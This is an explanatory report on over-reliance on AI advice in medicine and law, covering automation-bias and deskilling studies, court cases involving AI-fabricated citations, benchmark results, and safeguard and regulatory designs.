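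Many studies can't separate mistakes caused by AI advice from mistakes people would have made anyway. For example, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted every answer that matched a wrong AI suggestion as automation bias, although some of those trainees might have made the same mistake without AI.

The assistant seemed to raise accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lower it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. But the researchers classified a case as easy if the doctors without AI did well on it. Those doctors probably did well on some of the easy cases by luck, so the doctors with AI would tend to look worse by comparison. The same problem probably inflates the gain on hard cases.

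### When patients ask the chatbot themselves

A patient who consults a chatbot at home has less knowledge to judge its answer by. In the hedging experiment described earlier, people answered medical questions less accurately with an unreliable AI than with a web search alone.

Patients can also get little benefit from a chatbot that can identify the problem on its own. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care they should seek. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out details that the model needed, or didn't include in their answer a condition that it had correctly suggested.

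Bean's study used models that are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. It measured how well people and chatbots work together, so it is weak evidence about over-reliance. But it shows that a chatbot's high score on medical questions is poor evidence that patients will be safe using it.

When a chatbot wrongly tells a patient to wait, no doctor is there to correct the mistake, whereas a needless trip to the hospital takes up the patient's evening. A chatbot for patients should therefore ask about danger signs before it reassures anyone, and send them to a doctor if there is doubt.

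### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

Over-reliance might also affect the work that doctors do without AI. In late 2021, four centers in Poland introduced software that marks polyps during colonoscopies, and they switched it on or off depending on the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

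The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, but the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. The detection rate was still lower after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, as before. Three months is also short, and something else may have changed between autumn and winter.

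According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that detection rates fell more in centers that had started with higher rates. Chance could explain some of this, because centers that had been lucky in the first period would tend to see their rates fall anyway.

If the effect is real, it could make AI look better than it is, a possibility Budzyń and colleagues raise. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using AI. Once they use it on some days, they find adenomas in 30% of patients with AI and 22% without it. A trial comparing the two kinds of day would show a benefit of eight percentage points, even though detection with AI is only two points above the original rate.

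Some critics accept the finding but dispute what it means. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors with a reliable tool may shift their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the job, such as getting a clear view of the whole bowel. That would be harmful only if they could no longer manage when the tool failed. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate a hypothesis, and that trials should test whether the effect is real.

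A larger Norwegian study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
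| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

While they had the AI, only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. But the uncertainty range for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, almost as large as the Polish one, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

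The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that working with AI may change how doctors search, and that the change wears off once they stop using it. An earlier study cited by both teams found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when software was marking polyps. If Pedersen and colleagues are right, the doctors would have picked up a habit of waiting for the mark, which is easier to reverse than a lost skill.

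Trainees may face a different problem, because they could start relying on AI before they have learned to do the work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, calls this never-skilling. For example, a student who always asks a chatbot what might cause breathlessness may never learn to tell heart problems from lung problems. The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors showed no sign of never-skilling, though they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

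### Designing an adviser for clinicians

Inexperienced doctors seem most easily misled by wrong advice, but they also benefit most when the advice is correct. In Norway, only inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and in the Spanish simulation the doctors who did worst alone seemed to improve most. Restricting AI to senior staff would prevent some errors but give up much of its benefit. Adapting the design to the user and the task makes more sense.

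#### Should the doctor answer first?

Liu and colleagues describe a form of cognitive forcing in which trainees must explain their own reasoning to a supervisor before they see the AI's recommendation. This also gives the trainees practice and shows the supervisor what they know.

But answering before seeing the AI's advice can make doctors cling to their own view. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software's suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped when they came later. Answering first is therefore better suited to trainees, and to tasks where the doctor is at least as accurate as the AI. If the AI is much more accurate, an experienced doctor could instead record the examination findings, then see the AI's suggestions before settling on a diagnosis. This would keep the AI from influencing the recorded findings,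 but it still needs testing.

#### What should the doctor see?

The evidence should let the doctor check the answer quickly. On a scan, this might be a mark on the suspicious area. For a diagnosis based on symptoms, the system could show which findings support it and which don't fit. The results from Spitzer and colleagues support showing one diagnosis with its reasoning rather than a ranked list of five, at least when the model is wrong a fifth of the time.

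RSNA reports that Dratsch suggested showing doctors how confident the system is in each output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, supplied by three other language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their reasoning than the others.

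This is the most direct evidence that a warning can protect doctors from a chatbot's errors, but the test probably overstated the benefit. The researchers planted the errors, and other models may spot a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves. If all the models share a mistake, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong answer. The overall score also doesn't show whether doctors rejected more wrong advice, accepted more correct advice, or did both.

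#### When should the system hold back?

A diagnostic assistant could withhold advice when a case is unlike those it was tested on, or when its confidence is low and a specialist is available. It could also withhold advice on routine cases unless the doctor asks. The poorer results on easy cases in the Spanish simulation give some support for limiting advice on routine cases, though they may only reflect how the researchers sorted the cases.

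When software that marks polyps or tumors can't analyze a scan, for example because the image is blurred, it should display a message such as "not analyzed". Otherwise, doctors can easily take the absence of a mark to mean that there is nothing to find. In the eye-tracking study, readers missed more cancers when the AI had failed to mark them.

#### How does time pressure change the choice?

A doctor with ten minutes can read the AI's reasoning and look something up, but in an emergency, extra steps can do more harm than the errors they prevent. Sánchez describes a trial in which software detected blocked arteries in the brain and alerted the stroke team through a group message. Patients got treatment about 11 minutes sooner. Asking a doctor to write down an opinion before seeing the alert could use up much of that gain.

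A better safeguard in an emergency is to let the alert speed up preparation while a specialist looks at the scan. The team can stop preparing if the alert is false, and should still look for a blockage if there is no alert. This works only if false alarms are fairly rare. Sánchez also describes software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose alerts were wrong 88% of the time, so a ward that treated every alert as an emergency would spend most of that time on false alarms.

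### Monitoring what doctors accept and what they reject

The sepsis software also missed two-thirds of cases. Hundreds of American hospitals had used it before an independent evaluation showed how poorly it worked. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily tell how well a system performs across thousands of patients, and the hospital has to measure this for them.

The simplest figure to collect is how often doctors override the system, but it can mislead. Suppose an AI advises on 10,000 cases and is wrong in 500. Doctors override it in 400 cases and are right to do so in 250. If the hospital reviews only the overrides, it will find that most were justified and may conclude that its doctors are catching the AI's errors. But they missed the other 250 errors, a miss rate of 50%.

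To find those errors, the hospital has to check some of the advice that doctors accepted. About 2.6% of the 9,600 accepted recommendations were wrong, so a random sample of 400 would contain about ten errors, enough for a rough estimate. With a much better system, the hospital would need a larger sample, or it could compare recommendations with patients' later outcomes. The Swedish trial did this by counting cancers diagnosed between screenings.

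A change in the override rate is also hard to interpret by itself. If doctors override the system half as often as last year, the system may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking. The hospital can tell only by measuring separately how often the system is wrong and how often doctors miss its errors.

Doctors may have legal reasons to record why they disagreed with an AI. Sánchez notes that a doctor could be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. But if doctors have to explain every override and never an acceptance, agreeing becomes the easier choice. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of overrides and acceptances would be fairer.

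Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. If the AI helps, patients treated during that practice may receive worse care. Hospitals can avoid this by having doctors practice on simulations or old scans with known results. Some of those scans could also serve as sentinel tasks.

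### What American and European rules require

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover advice intended for patients or software that analyzes medical images, so an AI that reads mammograms still counts as a device.

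The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. There it discusses automation bias and treats urgent decisions as a particular concern, because a doctor may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. In the 2022 version, the FDA was also wary of software that gave a single answer. It is now more lenient when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

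This approach gives companies a reason to show their evidence, but it depends on what doctors are able to check, and they may not actually check it. The doctors in the 2025 trial had other resources, were free to ignore ChatGPT and had been trained to evaluate it, but its errors still misled them.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article also names automation bias as something they should be able to remain aware of. Most AI in medical devices is high-risk under the Act because the devices need approval from an outside body.

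As passed in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to emergency triage systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for triage systems and August 2028 at the latest for medical devices. A hospital buying a system therefore needs to check which category the system falls into and which date is in force.

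Doctors can be aware of automation bias and still accept wrong advice. The requirement that they can override the system is more concrete, but it doesn't ensure that they will do so when the system is wrong. Neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 14 limits the share of the system's errors that doctors may miss, so a hospital could use a system that complies with both while its doctors overlook most of the errors.

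## How does over-reliance arise in legal work, and which safeguards work there?

A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a court case exists, while a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. Looking up a citation is tedious but almost infallible, and a better system is most likely to do more harm where checks are like this. Law is therefore a good place to test Weidinger's claim. Unlike doctors, lawyers also have opponents with a strong reason to look for their mistakes.

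### The errors that courts have noticed

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two lawyers in a lawsuit against an airline filed a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them $5,000 in 2023, according to Fortune (2025).

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with false material from AI. He had found 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of that year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (*How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

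Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He told Robert that there aren't many cases, all things considered, and he doesn't consider made-up material a major problem.

He may be right, but his count can't show whether he is. A case enters the database only if somebody notices the error, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. The numbers could also fall because judges have tired of commenting on fake citations, and the counts for the latest quarters may rise as he finds more decisions.

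The count also doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Stanford researchers tried to estimate this for four state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in over a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. But an AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. If people are still using AI more each year, a falling count means the rate of noticed errors is falling even faster.

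The count also misses most legal work that no opponent reads, such as advice letters and contracts. A British case shows how long an error can go unnoticed in such work. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue prosecuting a boy over something he had allegedly done at the age of 11. Her written record referred three times to a court decision that doesn't exist, and the chief prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the boy's lawyers discovered the problem only after the CPS disclosed the record in October, during a court challenge. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer in a web search. The judges found that the false citation had made no difference to the outcome, but it might never have come to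 light without the challenge. It was not the first such incident at the CPS, according to Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026).

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) summarizes the Guardian's account. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had made up and attributed to a senior judge. In another case, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. The officer misused the tool rather than trusting it too much, so not all 25 cases involve over-reliance. Like Charlotin, the Bureau could count only problems that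 judges mentioned.

### Do newer models make up fewer cases?

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the responses. They counted a citation as false if it led to no real case or to a different case from the one named. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

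The error rate fell by a factor of about 20 from GPT-3.5 to the best GPT-4o model. Users would miss more false citations per hundred citations with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5 only if the share of false citations they missed rose by more than that factor. This is possible only if they had missed fewer than 5% of GPT-3.5's false citations. A lawyer who used to look up every citation and then stopped would meet this condition.

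Newer models also put more citations in each document and cite less famous cases. In the test, GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases that later courts had cited hundreds of times. A lawyer using a newer model therefore has more citations to check and will recognize fewer of them. A brief could contain more false citations than before even if each one is less likely to be false.

Charlotin thinks better models explain the decline in his quarterly figures during 2026. The rise between 2024 and 2025 seems to contradict this, but Liu and colleagues tested no models from 2026. The decline may also have come from lawyers switching to tools that search legal databases, or checking more.

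### Errors that look like ordinary legal writing

A citation to a real case can still fail to support a lawyer's claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority supports it for the court, date and stage of the case in question. Suppose a tenant's lawyer cites a real decision about deposits, but it concerned shops rather than homes, or a higher court has since overturned it. Checking that the decision exists would not reveal either problem.

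The AI company Harvey published a test of AI-written briefs in 2026. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Harvey has a commercial interest because it sells AI to law firms, and Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, the nonprofit whose court records Harvey used. Her article is evidence that these mistakes occur, but it doesn't say how often.

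Independent researchers have found high error rates too. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial research tools that search legal databases before answering. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the tools gave false or unsupported information on 17% to 33% of queries, while an earlier study found a rate of 58% or more for general-purpose models. The 17% to 33% includes wrong statements of law and real sources that didn't support the answer, although *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes it all as fabricated citations.

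*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Fifteen practicing American lawyers wrote and reviewed its 413 research questions and listed the points that a correct answer must contain. Thirteen models released between February and June 2026 answered the questions, with access to the web and a database of court decisions. An answer passed only if it contained every required point and all its links led to the authorities it cited.

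The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions. It scored 85.4% with partial credit, so its typical answer was mostly right but lacked something the lawyers thought essential. Across all models, answers lacked at least one of the most important points on 29.5% of questions. Only 4.3% of answers contained every point but failed because of a bad link.

A missing exception is harder to notice than a made-up case, because nothing in the answer points to it. A lawyer could confirm that every citation is real and still give the client the wrong advice. This is an error of omission, and checking citations mainly protects against errors of commission.

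The pass mark was strict, and no lawyers took the test under the same conditions, so the test doesn't show that lawyers would do better. Another AI model graded the answers, though in a trial it agreed with the majority of lawyers about as often as individual lawyers did. Newer models may score higher.

A firm might use these results to decide where to concentrate its checking. The average pass rate was 44.2% on health law and 14.9% on family law, and it was lower on questions that required reconciling several authorities. But more than half of the answers failed even in the best field, so a firm couldn't safely stop checking there.

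#### How fewer errors could leave as much harm

A new version of a system does little to reduce harm if it avoids only the mistakes that people would have caught anyway. Suppose an older system gets 12 in every 100 citations wrong. Ten are made-up cases, and two are real cases that it has misread. A suspicious lawyer catches 95% of the made-up cases and 30% of the misreadings. The new version makes up no cases, but it still misreads two. Because every citation she looks up is real, the lawyer starts reading the cases less closely and catches only 10% of the misreadings. On average, she now misses 1.8 errors per 100 citations, compared with 1.9 before.

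| Per 100 citations | Older system | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up cases | 10 | 0 |
| Misread cases | 2 | 2 |
| Made-up cases she misses | 0.5 | 0 |
| Misread cases she misses | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| All uncaught errors | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The error rate falls by five-sixths, but the number of uncaught errors hardly changes. If she caught fewer than 5% of the misreadings, the new version would leave more uncaught errors than the old one. An uncaught misreading might also do more damage than a made-up case, because her opponent can easily expose a made-up case but might overlook a misreading.

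This is the most plausible way for Weidinger's claim to hold in law, but the example doesn't show that it does. The figures are invented and assume that the new version misreads as many cases as the old one. If it also misread only half as many, she would miss at most one error per 100 citations, even if she stopped checking.

#### Has the shift happened?

Some legal journalists suspect that subtler errors are replacing made-up cases, but nobody has shown this. Harvey and Vals AI tested which errors models make, not which ones reach court, and neither test shows whether misreadings have become more common. A court ruling can show that such errors reach court. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions an October 2026 case in which someone admitted copying legal propositions from an AI tool in Westlaw, a leading research service, without checking them.

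If made-up cases become rarer, subtle errors will be a larger share of all errors even if their number stays the same. Lawyers also made mistakes before they had AI. Liu and colleagues tested AI citation checkers on briefs from before 2022, and one checker found more than ten citation errors that the writers had missed. To show a shift toward subtle errors, researchers would have to read a random sample of filings from several years and check what each cited case says.

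### Who is able to check?

#### Lawyers and their staff

Lawyers are trained to read cases and usually have access to a commercial database, but when they file false citations, they often blame a lack of time. Some have also relied on a junior colleague who relied on AI. The Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* describes a British immigration case in which a solicitor signed a claim form with false authorities. The solicitor said that a part-time trainee had drafted the grounds without verifying the references, but the judge did not accept that as an excuse.

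A supervisor may assume that the junior has read the cases, while the junior assumes that the supervisor will. Firms can avoid this by recording who read each case. Juniors also need to read cases to learn how. Lord Sales, a judge on the UK Supreme Court, has warned that people may gradually lose the ability to tell when AI is wrong. This is the legal version of never-skilling, and there is equally little evidence for it.

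#### People without a lawyer

In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), the barrister Matthew Lee classified 64 of his 100 entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer, 18 as involving lawyers, and 18 as mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that the figures don't show which group makes more errors. Judges may also be quicker to suspect AI when the person in front of them has no legal training.

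People without a lawyer often don't know that chatbots make up cases, and many have no access to a commercial legal database. How easily they can check a citation depends on the country. Canada has a free database with nearly all court judgments since 2001, and a tribunal there described checking a citation as a simple search. Free American databases have gaps, so someone who can't find a case can't tell whether it is fake or missing from the database.

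AI may help people who represent themselves in court write like lawyers without giving them a stronger case. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studied complaints that such people filed in American federal courts. Complaints with signs of AI drafting contained more citations, but judges dismissed them more often, and the people who filed them were no more likely to win. People with weak cases may have sued only because AI made it easier, and AI detectors can misclassify complaints, so this doesn't prove that AI hurt anyone's chances.

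Over-reliance on AI also burdens people other than the user. Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society of England and Wales, told the Guardian that judges now get 60 rambling pages written by AI where a lawyer would have written three.

When someone can't check a legal answer, the safest advice is often to see a person who can, but chatbots seem poor at referring people. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first source of help with civil legal problems. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services, though they did better at explaining the law, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). A legal chatbot for the public should therefore ask about deadlines first, and give the contact details of a legal aid office or court help desk before it drafts anything.

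#### Judges

Stanford HAI mentions that judges have issued rulings with AI errors too. A judge can introduce such an error directly or by signing an order that one side drafted with AI. The losing side can appeal, but appeals take money and time, and some people will accept the ruling instead.

An error in a judgment can also spread. The judgment is real, so anyone who looks it up will find it, and an AI research tool may retrieve it as an authority. A later brief could then repeat the error with a valid citation.

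The judiciary of England and Wales updated its AI guidance for judges in October 2025, and the new version discusses made-up material, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. But there is little evidence on how often judges use AI or how well they check its output. At a minimum, a judge should have someone look up every authority in a draft order, even if neither side has objected to it.

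### Designing a legal adviser step by step

Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks an AI whether a landlord who returns a deposit late loses the right to make deductions. The system can guard against errors at six points.

**The system should search a database of statutes and court decisions before it answers.** In the Vals AI test, Claude Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 42.9% with search tools and 8.7% without them. Searching prevents many made-up cases and helps the system find recent law. It doesn't stop the system from misreading a case or overlooking the one that matters most, and extra searching may not help. One model averaged over 100 tool calls per question and had a pass rate of 15.5%.

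A separate program should look up every citation to confirm that the case exists and its name matches, because a language model might confirm its own mistake. CourtListener, the Free Law Project's database, offers such a check for free and matches citations against more than 18 million records. This catches made-up cases and citations that lead to the wrong case, but not real cases that fail to support the argument.

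The program also needs to label citations it can't find as "not found" instead of "fake". In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 132 genuine citations had no match in CourtListener. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 searched elsewhere and flagged 25.0%.

**The system should show the passage it relies on** beside each claim, copied directly from the database so that the model can't alter the court's words. The lawyer can then see within seconds whether the court mentioned late deposits. This exposes misquotations and many misreadings, and it fits the wider evidence that people check more when the source is on the same page. But the passage might come from a dissenting judge or from a summary of the losing argument, and showing it can't reveal a contrary case that the system never found.

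Another AI can compare passages with claims, but it will make mistakes of its own. Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal texts and measured how well models found them:

| Checker | Errors found | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with search tools | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 with search tools found 83.2% of the misstated holdings but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained an error, far more than in a careful brief. By a rough calculation, in a brief with 100 citations, one of them wrong, Claude Opus 4.8 would raise about six false alarms and have a 63% chance of finding the error, so lawyers might soon start to ignore its warnings.

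**A citator helps check whether a decision is still good law.** This service tracks whether later courts have overturned or criticized a decision, so it would flag a deposit case that a higher court had reversed. Commercial citators require a subscription, and the Free Law Project is still building a free one. A citator doesn't show whether a valid decision applies to this tenant.

An AI system should label its own inferences, such as a conclusion that a court's ruling on late deposits for offices also applies to homes. The label shows the lawyer where to check for errors, but the lawyer still has to find them. In a draft brief, the system should also list every point it has conceded and every earlier argument it has left out, because a lawyer can easily overlook what is missing. The system may mislabel its own inference as a court's decision, so the labelling needs testing before lawyers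 depend on it.

**One safeguard is to require a person to read the cited cases.** A careful reader can catch a quotation taken out of context or a decision that turned on different facts. Spotting a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the client and their case, as Hicks points out. Reading the cited cases won't reveal an important one that the draft leaves out, so the lawyer should also do a short search of their own. It may help to write one sentence on what each case decided before comparing it with the AI's summary. This would be a form of cognitive forcing, though it is untested in legal work.

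Reading 30 cases at 20 minutes each takes ten hours, which could cancel out the time the AI saved. A sensible compromise is to read in full the few cases the argument depends on and check the displayed passages for the rest. A lawyer who doesn't have time even for that should cite fewer cases.

### Do sanctions and rules change behavior?

Lawyers kept filing made-up citations after the fine in *Mata*. Two years later Fortune reported at least 139 instances of briefs containing them, and Charlotin's count is now about 17 times as high. Part of that growth comes from better tracking, since he only started the database in April 2025, and part must come from wider use of AI. Sanctions may have prevented some cases, but American judges have written that lighter penalties weren't enough, and some now impose heavier ones.

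*Commit or Abstain?* reports that appellate courts now order lawyers to pay fees and fines and refer them to the bar. In England, the large law firm Pinsent Masons referred itself to its regulator in May 2026, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026). A disciplinary tribunal ended the English career of a foreign lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated quotes and citations in his own defense, Rose reported in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (2026).

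The size of the penalty could affect how much checking is worth a lawyer's time. Suppose a lawyer who never checks would file a made-up case in one brief out of 500, and a court would notice half the time. A $5,000 fine would then cost an average of $5 per brief, equal to one minute of work at $300 an hour. If the penalty were a lost career worth $1 million, the average cost would be $1,000 per brief, enough to justify more than three hours of checking.

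Now suppose the error is a misread case, equally common, but courts notice only one in 50. Even if the penalty is the loss of a career, the expected loss is then $40 per brief, which justifies eight minutes of checking. Sanctions therefore give lawyers a strong reason to make sure their cases exist, but a much weaker reason to read them. They also do little to deter people who don't know that a chatbot can make up a case. The calculation assumes lawyers know these risks, but many probably think it won't happen to them.

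#### Certificates

Some courts want lawyers to certify their citations. After a series of false citations, the tribunal that hears British immigration appeals changed its judicial review claim form so that lawyers must sign a statement that the authorities they cite exist. Proposed rules in the United States go further. The State Bar of California wants lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate, and a Texas proposal also covers quotations and holdings.

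A certificate's wording determines what lawyers have to check. Someone can truthfully certify that a case exists without having read it. A certificate that covers holdings at least makes the signer responsible for a misreading, though people can sign that without reading the case too. Like the verification reminder that Bo and colleagues tested, a certificate may lose its effect as people get used to it. No published comparison shows whether courts that require certificates receive fewer errors than similar courts that don't.

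Rules that require people to disclose AI use are less helpful. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, so almost every filing would soon carry a disclosure, and courts couldn't use it to decide which filings to check. Courts also couldn't enforce the rule reliably, because AI detectors disagree so much with one another.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, has treated lawyers and witnesses differently. Its 2026 consultation, *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, proposed no further rules for certain court documents if a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. In October the Council recommended that witnesses of fact declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements. The distinction makes sense because a court can look up a legal authority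 but not a witness's memory.

#### Guidance and training

In *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, a 2025 case about lawyers who had cited fake authorities, the High Court in London concluded that guidance alone was not enough. Legal Futures' *AI will hallucinate* describes an American firm that filed made-up citations despite having AI policies, training and oversight. This fits the results from Pakistan, where doctors who had taken a course on AI still followed its errors. But one firm's failure doesn't show that training is useless, since a firm whose training worked would never appear in such an article.

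Firms can make checking part of the work rather than rely on lawyers' promises to check. Before a brief goes out, its author could attach the passage that supports each claim and initial the cases they have read. Keeping the AI's chat logs also helps. When a junior solicitor in England quoted a statute that doesn't exist, the insolvency judge Mark Mullen read the logs and saw that the chatbot had produced nonsense.

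Courts could test whether these safeguards work by checking a random sample of filings each year, including those nobody has complained about. A clerk would look up each citation, read the passage and record whether it supports the claim. Comparing results from before and after a new rule would show whether the rule reduced misreadings as well as made-up cases, which Charlotin's database can't show.
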